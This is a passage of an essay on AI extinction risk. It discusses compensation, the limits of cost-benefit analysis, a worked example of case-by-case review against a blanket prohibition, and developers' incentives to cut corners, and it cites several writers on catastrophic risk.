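The test of whether winners could compensate losers doesn't work for extinction. After a fatal accident, a court can at least order compensation for the family, but after extinction nobody would be left to pay or be paid. AI developers could pay people beforehand, as employers do for dangerous work, but those who refused the money would face the same risk as those who took it. The factory's neighbours do have a stronger complaint than humanity would in one respect, because the factory's owners may live far away, whereas AI developers would die with everyone else.

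Nobody could learn from the mistake, either. A regulator who puts too low a price on safety will eventually see the deaths and can raise the price. Cost-benefit analysis depends on this kind of correction, and so do moral rules of thumb, which Sunstein expects to work well in the familiar situations that produced them. No one has experience of gambles with the whole species, so people have no more reason to trust their outrage about such gambles than to trust the calculations.

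A fixed prohibition can be the better policy if people who judge case by case sometimes get it wrong. Suppose developers propose 100 launches, of which 90 would be harmless and bring a benefit of 1 each, while ten would be catastrophes that cost 1,000 each. Reviewers assess each proposal and are right 99% of the time. Their expected result is

90 × 0.99 × 1 − 10 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 89.1 − 100 = −10.9.

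Banning all 100 launches scores zero, which is better. If the reviewers were right 99.9% of the time, they would score about 80 and the ban would be a serious mistake. The calculation is simplified, since a real extinction would also prevent later launches. But it shows why even very good judges might do better to commit to a rule in advance, especially if some would profit from saying yes.

This defence of a prohibition is itself a calculation, because somebody must still estimate how dangerous the launches are and how often reviewers err to know whether a ban on exceptions is worth having. Someone who follows Raz or Anderson might need no such estimate, because she may hold that nobody has the right to risk everyone's life, whatever the odds. Her rule is clear as long as refusing is safe. If waiting also carries some risk of extinction, for instance from a pandemic that AI could have stopped,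 she has to compare one danger to humanity with another. This is the same kind of comparison as 60 lives against 33, and it does not put a price on anyone.

The envelope game suggests a further reason not to rely on developers' own promises. If the company's large temptation were $500 million instead of $50 million, the average temptation would be $51.8 million, far more than the $10 million it could expect from staying safe. The company would cut corners without needing to check how large the temptation was, and the town would do best to close the plant at once. A developer of superintelligence may stand to gain on that scale. It would also share in the disaster, which the game leaves out, but this restrains only those who believe the danger is real. A developer's promise never to gamble with human lives therefore protects people least when the prize is largest. The town's threat to end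 the relationship would also be useless after an extinction.

A taboo on calculating would also silence people who warn of catastrophe. Hubinger gave a probability of more than 10%, Kent multiplied physicists' upper bound on the risk of a disaster by the world's population, and Russell compared AI with nuclear power stations. Companies would have even more reason to keep such numbers to themselves, and the public could not check them.

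A narrower taboo could let people state the risk of extinction but not argue that some benefit would justify it. That would condemn Bostrom but not Hubinger. But critics need Bostrom's kind of comparison too, because they can't object that a benefit is too small to justify the risk without weighing lives against prosperity. By his condition, for example, a company whose AI would make life only 2% better, without lengthening it, could not justify a 10% risk even if consent and future generations were ignored.

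A society could let anyone make these calculations in public but deny the power to act on them to those who would profit. Other people could still find mistakes in the calculations, which is the most useful part of explicit reasoning, and the rule would respect the protective argument's warning about whom to trust. People who think extinction risk is like assault, where the right amount is zero, would still object if a disinterested body approved a launch, while those who think it is more like pollution would object if the body refused one that could have saved millions of lives.
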